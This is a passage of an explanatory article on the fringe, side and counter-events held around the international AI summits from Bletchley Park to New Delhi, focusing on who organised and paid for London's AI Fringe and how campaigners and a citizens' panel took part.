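# Fringe and side events around the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

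## What counts as a fringe or side event at the AI summits?

At the international AI summits, governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments issue a joint declaration. The United Kingdom held the first summit in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Each host government runs its own programme, and other organisations hold events around it, from public talks and workshops to company receptions and protests. People tend to call all of these "side events" or "fringe events", although they differ a good deal in who authorised them and what they could realistically change.

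### The four summits

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. The UK government's public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), confined the agenda mainly to two dangers from "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation largely to other international and domestic processes. Much of what happened outside the summit concerned those subjects.

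Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, national leaders would meet online on the first day and digital ministers would meet in person on the second.

France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The agenda now covered public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit closed an "AI Action Week" that began on 6 February with a scientific conference, continued with a cultural weekend for the general public, and ended with more than 100 side events on 11 February alone.

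The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was larger still. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing, announced a five-day programme from 16 to 20 February 2026 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre, with over 300 exhibitors. Some official papers give narrower dates because they count only the high-level meetings (19 and 20 February in the calls for events, 18 and 19 February at the head of the declaration). The next summit is in Geneva, Switzerland, on 21 and 22 June 2027.

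### How the official track works

The official track is the invitation-only part of a summit, made up of the host government's programme and the negotiation of the summit's declaration and commitments. Before Bletchley, Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, announced that there would be around 100 attendees, divided roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, quoted him as saying this meant "very tough decisions about invitations" and reported that many start-ups and investors had wanted to come. The final number was nearer 150, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

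The discussions at Bletchley took place behind closed doors, although the government published summaries of the roundtables, as the law firm Sidley noted in *'World-First' Agreement on AI Reached* (2023). For the Paris summit, more than 800 people from companies, research and non-governmental organisations joined preparatory "contact groups" from the summer of 2024, and a broad forum filled the first day at the Grand Palais. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the more selective events that followed: a dinner at the Élysée Palace for leaders and "a few leading figures in artificial intelligence", and a plenary the next day for heads of state and government with selected guests. In New Delhi, the Indian Prime Minister's Office also scheduled a separate leaders' plenary for 19 February, in the middle of a week of exhibitions and panels.

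Diplomats largely settle the declaration before the leaders arrive. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported for Reuters that Britain published the text on the summit's opening day, which suggests it was agreed beforehand. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a draft of the Paris declaration dated 30 January 2025. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note of 7 February, gave member states' delegations the text "to be adopted" three days later, with the number of participating countries still marked "XX". On the eve of the plenary, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*, relayed predictions that Britain and the United States would refuse to sign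 the declaration as it stood. By then a government's practical choice was whether to sign, and both refused.

The evidence from New Delhi is firmer, because two complete versions of the text exist. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, six days before the summit week began. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the non-binding declaration came out late on Saturday, a day after most people expected it, endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations. Despite the delay, the final text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has the same paragraphs and promises as the draft. It corrects the spelling and a few grammatical errors ("complimentarily" became "complementarity") and adds the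 list of endorsers, which has 89 entries.

### Five kinds of event

Three tests sort the events around this official track: who approves the event, who pays for it, and whose name it carries.

| Kind of event | Who approves it | Who pays | Whose name it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe event | Its organisers alone | Organisers and their sponsors | Its own |
| Recognised side event | The host government's summit team | Organisers | Its own, with the summit's name or logo |
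| Pre-summit event | IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme | Organisers, with a government grant in exceptional cases | Its own, with the summit logo |
| Main-summit session | IndiaAI, which also allots the room | IndiaAI provides the room, organisers cover the rest | The summit's, with the organiser's brand beside it |
| Counter-event | Its organisers alone | Organisers and their supporters | Its own, in opposition to the summit |

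The first category takes its name from the AI Fringe, a week of events held from 30 October to 3 November 2023 and centred on talks at the British Library in London. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) described it as "run completely independently" of the government's meeting, and the AI Fringe's own paper, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, calls it "a separate event". It had private sponsors and its own brand, but the organisers presented it as a complement to the summit.

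A side event needs permission to be officially recognised. Under the Paris summit's *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, a committee from the summit team reviewed applications, organisers bore the costs, and successful applicants could use the logo. The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation, held a workshop that fits this category at its Paris office on 11 February 2025. Its announcement, *African engagement in global AI governance*, called the workshop a "targeted side event of the AI Action Summit" with support from the French foreign ministry. That support is slightly at odds with the charter, under which organisers were to expect no help from the French government, "financial or otherwise". The announcement is also weaker evidence of recognition than a committee decision would be.

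Pre-summit events fall under India's affiliation scheme, which formally links outside events to the summit. Affiliated events get benefits such as branding and take on duties such as writing a report. The Tribune's *AI4India announces Pre-Summit Event for AI Impact Summit 2026 at IIT Delhi* (2025) describes a typical case. AI4India, which presents itself as a public-interest initiative, announced an "official Pre-Summit Event" at IIT Delhi for 23 January 2026, where start-ups and research teams would show their work. Its partners included the chip company Intel.

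A main-summit session takes place inside the official venue. Under IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals Organizing Events at the India - AI Impact Summit 2026*, a think tank whose panel proposal was accepted would receive a room at Bharat Mandapam, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, and a place in the summit's printed schedule. It would have to pay for its speakers' travel, interpretation and technical equipment. The same document describes the session as part of the official programme but states that the government does not endorse anything said in it. IndiaAI could also move or cancel the session, whereas no host government had that power over the AI Fringe.

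On the first day of the Paris summit, the philosopher Éric Sadin and the French journalists' union SNJ held a "counter-summit" at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the Grand Palais. *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), a statement of support from the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, a group of artists' and authors' unions, said the meeting would open a democratic debate and hear testimony about the effects of AI on people's work and lives. The three tests cannot distinguish such a counter-event from a fringe event, because the organisers of both approve their own event, find their own money and use their own name. The two differ only in purpose, and the boundary is not sharp, because an independent meeting can include a good deal of criticism without existing to oppose the summit.

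#### A company's event under the summit logo

A company's own event with the summit logo on the banner is harder to classify. Suppose that Intel had been the sole host of the January event in Delhi. IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals* for pre-summit events was expressly open to private companies, so Intel could have applied, paid for the event itself and displayed the summit logo beside its own. This would not have made it a government event or one the government had endorsed, though a visitor might well have assumed either. The call allowed organisers to use the logo to promote their event but ruled out any implied approval of "content, speakers, or outcomes". It also made organisers liable for claims arising from what they did.

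An event counts as a pre-summit event if IndiaAI approved it, and the logo is evidence only of that approval. A "partner" can be an organisation that gave money, provided a speaker or just had its name on a poster.

The same sort of evening held without approval is a fringe event, however commercial it is. For example, Faculty, a British AI company and a sponsor of the AI Fringe, invited guests to a cocktail bar on 2 November 2023 to celebrate both the summit and the Fringe. The company timed the party to the summit but needed nobody's consent to hold it.

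### Why organisations hold them

Fringe events exist partly because places at the summits are scarce. When a government invites 100 or 150 people, everyone else with an interest must meet elsewhere, preferably nearby. On the afternoon before the Bletchley summit opened, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and the AI company Conjecture held talks in a hall next to the park. London Futurists advertised the event as *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* and promised that some of the summit's participants would be on the panel or in the audience, which gave people without an invitation a chance to speak to them.

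Other organisers openly sought contacts or attention. Faculty's invitation offered "top-tier networking", and IndiaAI advertised "official co-branding and visibility" to anyone who would host a pre-summit event. Demand for these events starts early. *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, from digitalswitzerland, announced a "major global side event" along with the summit's date.

A third group arose from disagreement with the summits' agendas. The AI Fringe set out to discuss topics beyond frontier AI because the British summit would discuss little else. In Paris, by contrast, some side events dwelt on loss of human control while leaders talked about speeding AI up, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It added that participants outside business seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some campaigners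 rejected the summit itself. *AI Action Summit*, by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, treated the Paris meeting as a campaign to accelerate AI and presented Hiatus, a coalition the group had initiated, as a way to resist it.

### Input channels, uptake and the calendar

Many organisers also hope to influence the summit, but an event can have an input channel for years without any uptake. An input channel is a route by which the event's conclusions could reach officials, such as a required report, a working group or an official in the room. Uptake is the traceable appearance of those conclusions in an official agenda, text, commitment or later policy.

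Independent events can also have channels to regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which links four British regulators, listed senior staff from all four as speakers on its panel at the AI Fringe (DRCF, 2023). They could have taken what they heard back to their agencies, though their presence does not show that they did.

Britain also set up a formal channel into the planning for Bletchley. The government partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK on workshops between 11 and 25 October 2023, and promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning". Officials then published a summary of this wider engagement, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), and warned that including a view did not mean endorsing it. The summary recorded a call for a "synthesised assessment of the globally available evidence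 base". On 2 November the countries at Bletchley agreed to support such a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The call came before the agreement and closely resembles it, but the government wrote the summary and may already have had the report in mind. Stronger evidence that the workshops influenced the decision would be a draft that changed after them, or an official document that credited them with the idea.

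An event's date can rule out any influence on a summit declaration, since nothing said after governments have agreed the text can alter it. The regulators' panel in London took place on 2 November, a day after the Bletchley Declaration. Under the Paris charter, recognised side events were to be held on 11 February 2025 and followed by a written report, but delegations already had the statement by 7 February. In New Delhi, the main-summit sessions took place in the week after the revised declaration had been circulated.

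Reports from India's pre-summit events had a better chance of reaching officials before the draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026. The events could take place from 11 August 2025 to 31 January 2026, and organisers had to report within seven days. The report on an autumn workshop could therefore reach officials months before the draft, but the report on an event held on the last permitted day could be filed as late as 7 February.

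Events held too late to affect a summit can still try to influence national policy or the next summit. The AI Fringe released its paper for policymakers three months after Bletchley, as the British government was publishing its response to a consultation on AI regulation.

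## Who organised and paid for the AI Fringe in London?

Milltown Partners, a communications and public policy consultancy, ran the first AI Fringe with 23 partner organisations, including technology companies, charities and research bodies. The event lasted from the Monday before the Bletchley summit to the Friday after it. The paper the organisers published afterwards gives no budget, and how the week was funded remains largely unknown.

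### Five days at the British Library

The main programme took place at the Knowledge Centre, the British Library's conference venue. According to AIhub, Monday's theme was "AI for everyone" and Tuesday's was how to define AI safety in practice. Wednesday's sessions covered biology, people, culture and climate, and Thursday's covered work, safety, law and democracy. On Friday, speakers discussed what should happen next.

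Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the opening speech, *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*. She praised several British AI companies, promoted a £100 million fund for AI in health care and defended the government's attention to dangers that might never materialise. She told the audience that "the greatest risk of all is us doing nothing". Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, noted the unfortunate timing of a cyberattack on the British Library.

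Most of the sessions that followed covered subjects the summit had left aside. One of Monday's first panels was about the "hype cycle", the swing between inflated hopes for a technology and disappointment with it. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, appeared with the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, John Thornhill of the Financial Times and Shaheen Sayed, who ran the consultancy Accenture in the UK, Ireland and Africa. In *The first AI Fringe* (2023), a preview Faculty published four days earlier, Warner argued that AI is safer when people apply it to narrow problems with a set goal. His example was forecasting when hospital patients will go home, so that staff can free up beds. Sayed described strong demand for AI from banks, insurers and communications companies.

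An afternoon panel discussed how to stop AI from widening the gaps in society. The speakers were Harriet Harman, a Labour MP, Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line, and Linda Bonyo, who founded the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub. Bonyo described her own difficulties in getting into Britain. Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, recorded that Bonyo then asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa. Visa rules limited how open any event in London could be. People abroad could watch online, but only those who could enter the country could ask a question from the floor or meet officials in person.

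Later that day the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox hosted a discussion of consultations that Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, had held around the country. The researchers feared that debates about responsible AI would ignore the concerns of regional economies, and Lane Fox added an example from meetings in Doncaster. Gina Neff, who wrote the diary, directed a technology research centre at Cambridge and led Responsible AI UK's strategy group. Her diary is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of the week, but her programme was a partner in the event.

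On Tuesday Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, gave a keynote on defining AI safety. Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe spoke about verifying where digital content comes from. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, took part in a fireside chat on why the conversation was necessary. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt discussed the benefits of AI safety with Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP. Neff quoted Shadbolt as saying that frontier models were not conscious "and won't become so". He also wanted schools to teach children a new kind of digital civics, since AI would affect many public services at once.

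The sessions on the next two days were more specialised. Wednesday's covered the creative industries, climate, biotechnology and public involvement in decisions about AI. Anna Marie Wagner of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a keynote on the history of DNA, and Marcus Bokkerink of the Competition and Markets Authority gave one on consumers and competition. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), Thursday's programme began with the future of work. Its speakers included Smith again, Lloyds Banking Group's head of data and AI ethics, a director from Faculty, researchers from the Institute for the Future of Work and an official from the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

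Other sessions that day covered elections and misinformation, open-source AI, and fairness, bias and the law. The law firm Clifford Chance complained in its review of the week, *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023), that talk about bias often ends in general advice, such as auditing algorithms or building diverse teams. The firm thought the week's events had gone further by discussing who gains and loses power through AI. It also reported cautious interest in using AI to detect bias.

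The regulators' panel also took place on Thursday. Kate Jones, chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), introduced senior staff from the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. They discussed the four agencies' joint work on AI and a planned "AI and Digital Hub", according to the DRCF's account the following day (DRCF, 2023).

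On the last day, several people from the official summit came to the British Library. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's summit representative, appeared with Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman. British and American officials joined Bonyo for another session. Bennett and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had both attended the summit, appeared in a third. The People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public who had followed the week's events, then gave its verdict.

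### Events elsewhere and the audience

The AI Fringe also listed events held by other organisations. Donelan mentioned events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) announced two events at Science Gallery London, the university's public gallery, one on whether AI could fix climate change and the other on ethics and governance. The Institute for the Future of Work ran a meeting on employment under the Fringe name. Digital Science, a technology company, held one of its regular evenings of talks as part of the programme. Its *FuturePub London* said the company had chosen the date and theme to start conversations about AI and research ahead of the summit.

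This arrangement makes the size of the Fringe hard to measure, because a university could list a climate talk it had already planned as a Fringe event. The British Library programme is a better guide to what Milltown and its partners organised themselves.

Members of the public could register to attend or follow the talks online, unlike the discussions at Bletchley, which were closed. The regulators' forum, DRCF, announced that the organisers would livestream every session, and Clifford Chance reported afterwards that all were available on the Fringe's YouTube channel. Students were in the audience on the first day, according to Neff, who met some of them at lunch.

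How many people used that access is unknown. The AI Fringe described its success as evidence of an "appetite" for discussion of AI, but its paper gives no attendance figure for the Library and no count of online viewers. Clifford Chance, Faculty and the regulators gave no figures either. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, Mercedes Bunz, an academic at King's, was pleased to see the British Academy and Google DeepMind taking part alongside smaller research groups. King's had also supplied speakers and venues. Her comment is about the organisations on the programme, and the mix of people in the audience may have been quite different.

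### What Milltown Partners did

Several organisations said they had helped to put on the AI Fringe, but the accounts agree that Milltown was in charge. Donelan thanked Milltown at the start of her speech. Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel, said that Milltown "ran the AI Summit Fringe" and credited Lex Harrison, a director at the firm, and his team with being open to a panel of members of the public. Clifford Chance wrote that it had "helped to organise" the event alongside Milltown, Google DeepMind, Faculty, the Alan Turing Institute and others, which suggests that some partners took an active part in the organising. Clifford Chance did not explain how they had divided the work or who chose the speakers.

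According to Connected by Data, the Fringe "grew organically" from a wish to bring industry, academia and civil society together to discuss AI's present effects on society as well as existential dangers. The organisers' stated goals included giving a platform to groups that earlier debates had left out. They also wanted to "showcase the UK's thriving ecosystem", which is closer to trade promotion and matches much of what Donelan said in her speech.

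Such an event fits Milltown's ordinary business. The firm has more than 180 staff in London, Brussels, Dublin and three American cities, according to its current entry in Best in Brussels' *Best consultancies*, a directory of lobbying and advisory firms. Its policy staff include people who have held senior posts in governments, European institutions, Google and Facebook. Milltown says on its website that its employees own it and that its clients include global investors and "established and emerging technology companies". A week-long event with ministers, regulators and AI companies would be useful to a firm that sells advice on dealing with all three, whether or not it made money from the event.

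It is not clear which AI companies were paying Milltown for advice in the autumn of 2023. When the firm describes itself, it gives types of client but no names. Its clients may be listed in the register of lobbying firms published by the PRCA, a trade body for the public relations industry. Milltown employed former Google staff, but that does not establish that Google was a client. Google DeepMind and Faculty were both partners in the event. If either was also a client, Milltown was choosing speakers for a public debate about AI while advising a company with a direct interest in the outcome.

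One commercial tie between Milltown Partners and a Fringe partner is on record. Milltown's website lists *Responsible AI in Practice*, a report on public expectations of AI that it produced "in partnership with Clifford Chance", a law firm. Clifford Chance evidently saw some marketing value in being a Fringe partner. At the foot of its article on the Fringe, it advertised the report, offered legal updates and claimed to be the only law firm among the partners.

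### The 24 partners

The Fringe's paper ends with links to 24 partners, including Milltown itself. The organisers described them as coming from "industry, civil society and academia" but did not sort them into those groups. Some of the groupings below are debatable.

| Kind of organisation | Partners |
|---|---|
| Companies (10) | Accenture, Barclays Eagle Labs, Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court, Workday |
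| Trade and standards bodies (3) | BSI, Startup Coalition, techUK |
| Civil society and other non-profit organisations (7) | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI |
| Academic and research bodies (4) | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering |

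Ten companies and two business lobbies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, make up half of the list. Only some of the companies develop AI. Google DeepMind builds frontier models, while Faculty and Accenture help other organisations use AI. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, and Phoenix Court is a venture capital group. BSI, the national standards body, fits neither industry nor civil society very well.

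The non-profit row also mixes different kinds of organisation. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, and Mozilla combines a foundation with a company that makes a web browser. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work are research organisations, so "civil society" here does not mean groups with a mass membership. No trade union was on the list, although work was one of the main subjects of the week.

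The list also omits Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel and helped edit the paper, so it doesn't include everyone who contributed.

### Who paid?

Faculty, one of the Fringe's private sponsors, also called itself a "proud founding partner" of the event. In its preview, Faculty gave no amount and did not explain whether founding partners contributed money, staff, speakers or a combination. The paper gives no sums for any partner, and no figure for the total cost is available.

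The 24 partners may not all have paid. In events like this, a partner may give money, but it may equally lend a room, organise a panel or promote the programme to its members. Milltown might have charged the sponsors a fee or absorbed some of the cost as marketing for itself, and the published material is compatible with either.

In the AI Fringe's paper, civil society contributors praised the work on show but said that much of it ran on "good will without proper support". They asked the government to fund the organisations doing it. This suggests that nobody fully reimbursed non-profit groups for the staff time they spent on the Fringe, although the contributors were describing their work in general and did not say who paid their expenses that week.

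The People's Panel was funded separately from the rest of the Fringe. Connected by Data listed its funders as the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, the Mozilla Foundation and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. It urged organisers of similar events to budget for such a panel, arguing that it costs little relative to the whole event, but did not give the cost of either the panel or the Fringe when making this argument. The list of panel funders does not show who paid for the venue or the livestream.

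### Was the AI Fringe "completely independent"?

AIhub's phrase "completely independently" referred only to the Safety Summit, and King's College London similarly called the Fringe "independent from, but complementary to" the government's meeting. Neither phrase refers to independence from the technology industry, on which the evidence is very different.

#### Independence from the government

The evidence supports the claim well as far as control goes. No government department was among the partners, and there is no sign that officials approved the programme or could cancel a session. Speakers discussed bias, jobs, competition and elections in a week when ministers wanted attention on frontier AI. Civil society contributors to the Fringe's paper called the planned focus of the government's new AI Safety Institute "too narrow".

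The Fringe nevertheless had close ties to the summit. Donelan opened the Fringe and described events like it as "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of wider society heard. Clifford and McLean helped to close it. Of the four institutions that had hosted official workshops before the summit, all but the Royal Society were also Fringe partners: the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Public research money supported partners such as the Turing Institute and Responsible AI UK. Sana Khareghani, Responsible AI UK's policy lead and a former head of the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, spoke on the first day.

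None of this gave the government control, but Milltown depended on the goodwill of ministers and officials for some of its most prominent speakers, so it had a reason not to embarrass its guests. Nobody has produced evidence that this changed the programme. The AI Fringe is best described as an independently run event on friendly terms with the government, which publicly welcomed it and benefited from it.

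#### Independence from industry

A commercial consultancy ran the Fringe, companies helped to organise it and at least one AI company sponsored it. The organisers did not present it as independent of industry. Faculty's preview called OpenAI, whose products were debated that week, "our partner", but this referred to a separate business relationship, and OpenAI was not on the Fringe's list.

Partner companies were well represented on stage. Two of the four people on the hype panel came from Faculty and Accenture, which both sell AI services to other businesses. Warner's advice to choose narrow applications may well be sound, but it also describes the sort of work Faculty does. A speaker from Ginkgo Bioworks gave a keynote, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer took part in the final day's sessions.

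The prominent places given to non-profit partners weaken that pattern as evidence of paid access. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a keynote, and the Institute for the Future of Work had much of Thursday's session on work. Partnership may have helped an organisation to get on stage, but it was not a requirement, since Meta, Adobe and Lloyds all had speakers without appearing on the partner list. No document ties a speaking slot to a payment.

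Industry may also have influenced the choice of topics, which is harder to trace. The programme covered harms such as discrimination and job losses, and it included regulators who could act against companies. Its published outline had no session on whether governments should stop companies from building more powerful models, although individual speakers may have discussed it. Clifford Chance noted that participants at Bletchley itself had raised a possible pause. A full list of proposed and rejected sessions would show how far the partners shaped the agenda, but none is public.

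### The later editions and the gap in Seoul

The AI Fringe returned on 5 June 2024 as a much smaller event, two weeks after the AI Seoul Summit it was meant to complement. *AI Fringe 2024* (Smith, 2024) describes a half-day event with two panels and a closing address. The first panel reviewed the past year's progress on AI safety, and the second considered the obstacles to responsible and trustworthy AI. The closing address was about the next summit, in France. The organisers kept the three goals of the first edition and again put recordings online.

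It is unclear what side events, if any, took place in Seoul itself around the summit. The British accounts of the Fringe mention none, but they are unlikely to cover events there. Korean universities, companies or campaign groups may have held meetings that went unreported in English, so Korean sources would need to be searched before concluding that the Seoul summit had no fringe.

The February 2025 edition was larger, with at least two days of events. RAi UK's *AI Fringe 2025* (2025) lists the second day at the British Library's Knowledge Centre on 12 February, from 8.30am to 5.30pm. This was the day after the Paris summit ended, and the organisers wanted to explore the summit's themes and outcomes. Responsible AI UK, again a partner, hosted an hour on international research, with examples of projects from Asia, Latin America and Africa.

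Plexal's *AI Action Summit and AI Fringe* (2025) calls the London event "Milltown Partners' AI Fringe event", so the consultancy was evidently still in charge. Plexal, an innovation company that helps to run a British laboratory for AI security research, sent one executive to Paris and another, Darren Lewis, to London. Lewis joined a roundtable on the National Data Library, a government plan to make public data easier to use. The Startup Coalition, one of the 2023 partners, led the discussion. Lewis came away thinking that security, safety and ethics still needed defenders while the United States pushed for speed.

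By then Kyle, who had closed the first Fringe as an opposition spokesman, was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. His government had just refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

In 2026 the AI Fringe name was still in use, but for a smaller event. Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* is an invitation to a panel discussion and drinks reception in London after the New Delhi summit. People from civil society, industry, academia and the British government who had been in India were to report on what had happened and what Britain should do next. There is no sign of a full programme that year.

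The invitation had a different tone from 2023's "AI for everyone". Guests had to register to learn the address, and the organisers offered them a chance to "connect with fellow leaders" in AI policy and practice. An evening reception can be useful to people who already work in the field, but it offers the public much less than five days of open talks with every session online.

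## How did campaigners and members of the public take part in the Bletchley week?

Campaigners protested in an open letter and held their own one-day forum. A panel of 11 members of the public spent four days at the AI Fringe and wrote recommendations. Connected by Data helped to coordinate the letter, was due to speak at the forum and ran the panel.

### The open letter

On Monday 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated it with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and "a closed door event". They wrote that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement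 had been "selective and limited". They wanted these groups to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* named Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the unions Unite and Unison among the letter's signatories. The International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, also signed the letter, though its members did not vote on it.

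The UK government's list of confirmed attendees supports part of the complaint. It includes the trade body techUK but no trade unions. Civil society was better represented, with 46 entries under "academia and civil society", compared with 40 companies and related bodies. Most of the 46 are universities, research institutes and think tanks, but they include the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, are also on the list.

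Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative, had attributed the short guest list to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government also pointed to 24 preparatory events, most of them with a minister present, and described the exercise as a "truly inclusive public dialogue". The events it listed were largely for professionals, such as roundtables with business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks, though it also mentioned community groups and online questions. Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, objected that few if any of these discussions had directly involved members of the public.

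The letter is the best-known statement of this complaint, but it did not prompt the forum or the panel, because the organisers had announced both about three weeks earlier. The complaint also predated the letter. On 7 October, Coldicutt (2023) wrote in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* that people in civil society had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. With less than a month to go, she no longer expected them to succeed.

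The letter reached journalists. The campaign's log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week from 30 October, including the Financial Times, the BBC and two international news agencies. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* also credited the letter with "forcing politicians to address the role of workers and civil society", but its account of the campaign names no politician who did so.

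### The AI and Society Forum

Promising Trouble produced the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection, a London museum, on 31 October. It is the community-focused arm of Careful Trouble, a small organisation run by Rachel Coldicutt that studies the social effects of technology. Coldicutt intended the event for campaigners, activists and "experts by experience", people who know a problem from living with it. She particularly wanted those without the backing of a big institution.

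There were 154 free tickets. According to the registration page, *AI and Society Forum*, the organisers would release them in three batches and reserve some for each of five groups: "changemakers", think tanks and policymakers, academics, funders and other social-purpose institutions, and business. They hoped this would make room for people under-represented at the Fringe and the summit. Coldicutt promised a couple of keynote speakers and said attendees would shape most of the rest of the day.

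Two weeks after the event, Coldicutt (2023) reported in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* that 150 people had come and that 40 contributors had taken part in 18 sessions. The subjects included racial stereotyping, automation in schools, labour organising and the use of AI at borders. In Careful Trouble's *2023 in review* (2023), one of her colleagues recalled a talk by Abdo Hassan on "data activism", which means citizens using data and AI for their own ends. One of his examples was software that spots Belgian politicians using their phones in parliament and tags them on social media.

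It is hard to judge how much the attendees shaped the day. The organisers had invited speakers in advance, and a programme of 18 sessions needs a lot of planning. Monckton Chambers, a barristers' chambers, advertised one of its members as a speaker in *AI and Society Forum event* (2023). According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023), all three coordinators of the open letter were also due to speak.

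Coldicutt described the audience as "150 civil society changemakers", although the organisers had also reserved tickets for business and academia. She gave no breakdown. The only government figure she mentioned was Ed Husic, Australia's Minister for Industry and Science, who came for a "side conversation" in the afternoon. Australia was on the Bletchley list, so his government could have raised the Forum's concerns there, but there is no account of what he heard.

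It is not clear who funded the Forum. Coldicutt named no funder when she announced it, and neither did Careful Trouble in its two later accounts. Careful Trouble may have covered some of the cost itself, since it earns money from client work and Coldicutt called it a "self-financing studio". It is also unclear whether the Wellcome Collection charged for the rooms.

The Forum also produced little in writing. Coldicutt had said its purpose was to "write an alternative agenda" for the summit, but afterwards she offered readers only a video of the day and a form for anyone interested in further meetings. Promising Trouble did contribute, along with five other organisations, to the civil society chapter of the AI Fringe's paper. Some of the Forum's ideas may have reached policymakers that way, but the chapter combines the contributors' views without attributing them.

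Despite its "alternative agenda", the Forum is better described as a fringe event than a counter-event, because its organisers wanted a wider discussion of AI governance and did not set out to stop the summit. Coldicutt was also willing to appear with people from the industry, and around the same time she recorded a panel at Science Gallery London with a speaker from Google DeepMind.

### How the People's Panel worked

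In the People's Panel on AI, a small group heard evidence, discussed it with the help of facilitators and tried to agree on recommendations. The social research firm Hopkins Van Mil announced on 11 October that it would run the discussions (*Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*, 2023). The project took six weeks from design to delivery.

#### Selection

The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such panels by lottery, sent details to people who had already agreed to hear about opportunities to take part. According to Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), more than 490 were interested, and the foundation drew a "random stratified sample" of 12, chosen by lot in a way that kept the group mixed. *Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, lists the criteria as age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, deprivation, and whether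 people lived in a town or the countryside.

The 12 were between 22 and 70 years old, and half were women. They came from across England, with nobody from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Their occupations included civil servant, carer and tearoom owner. Only 11 took part in the final recommendations, and the bulletins do not explain why.

#### Four days in London

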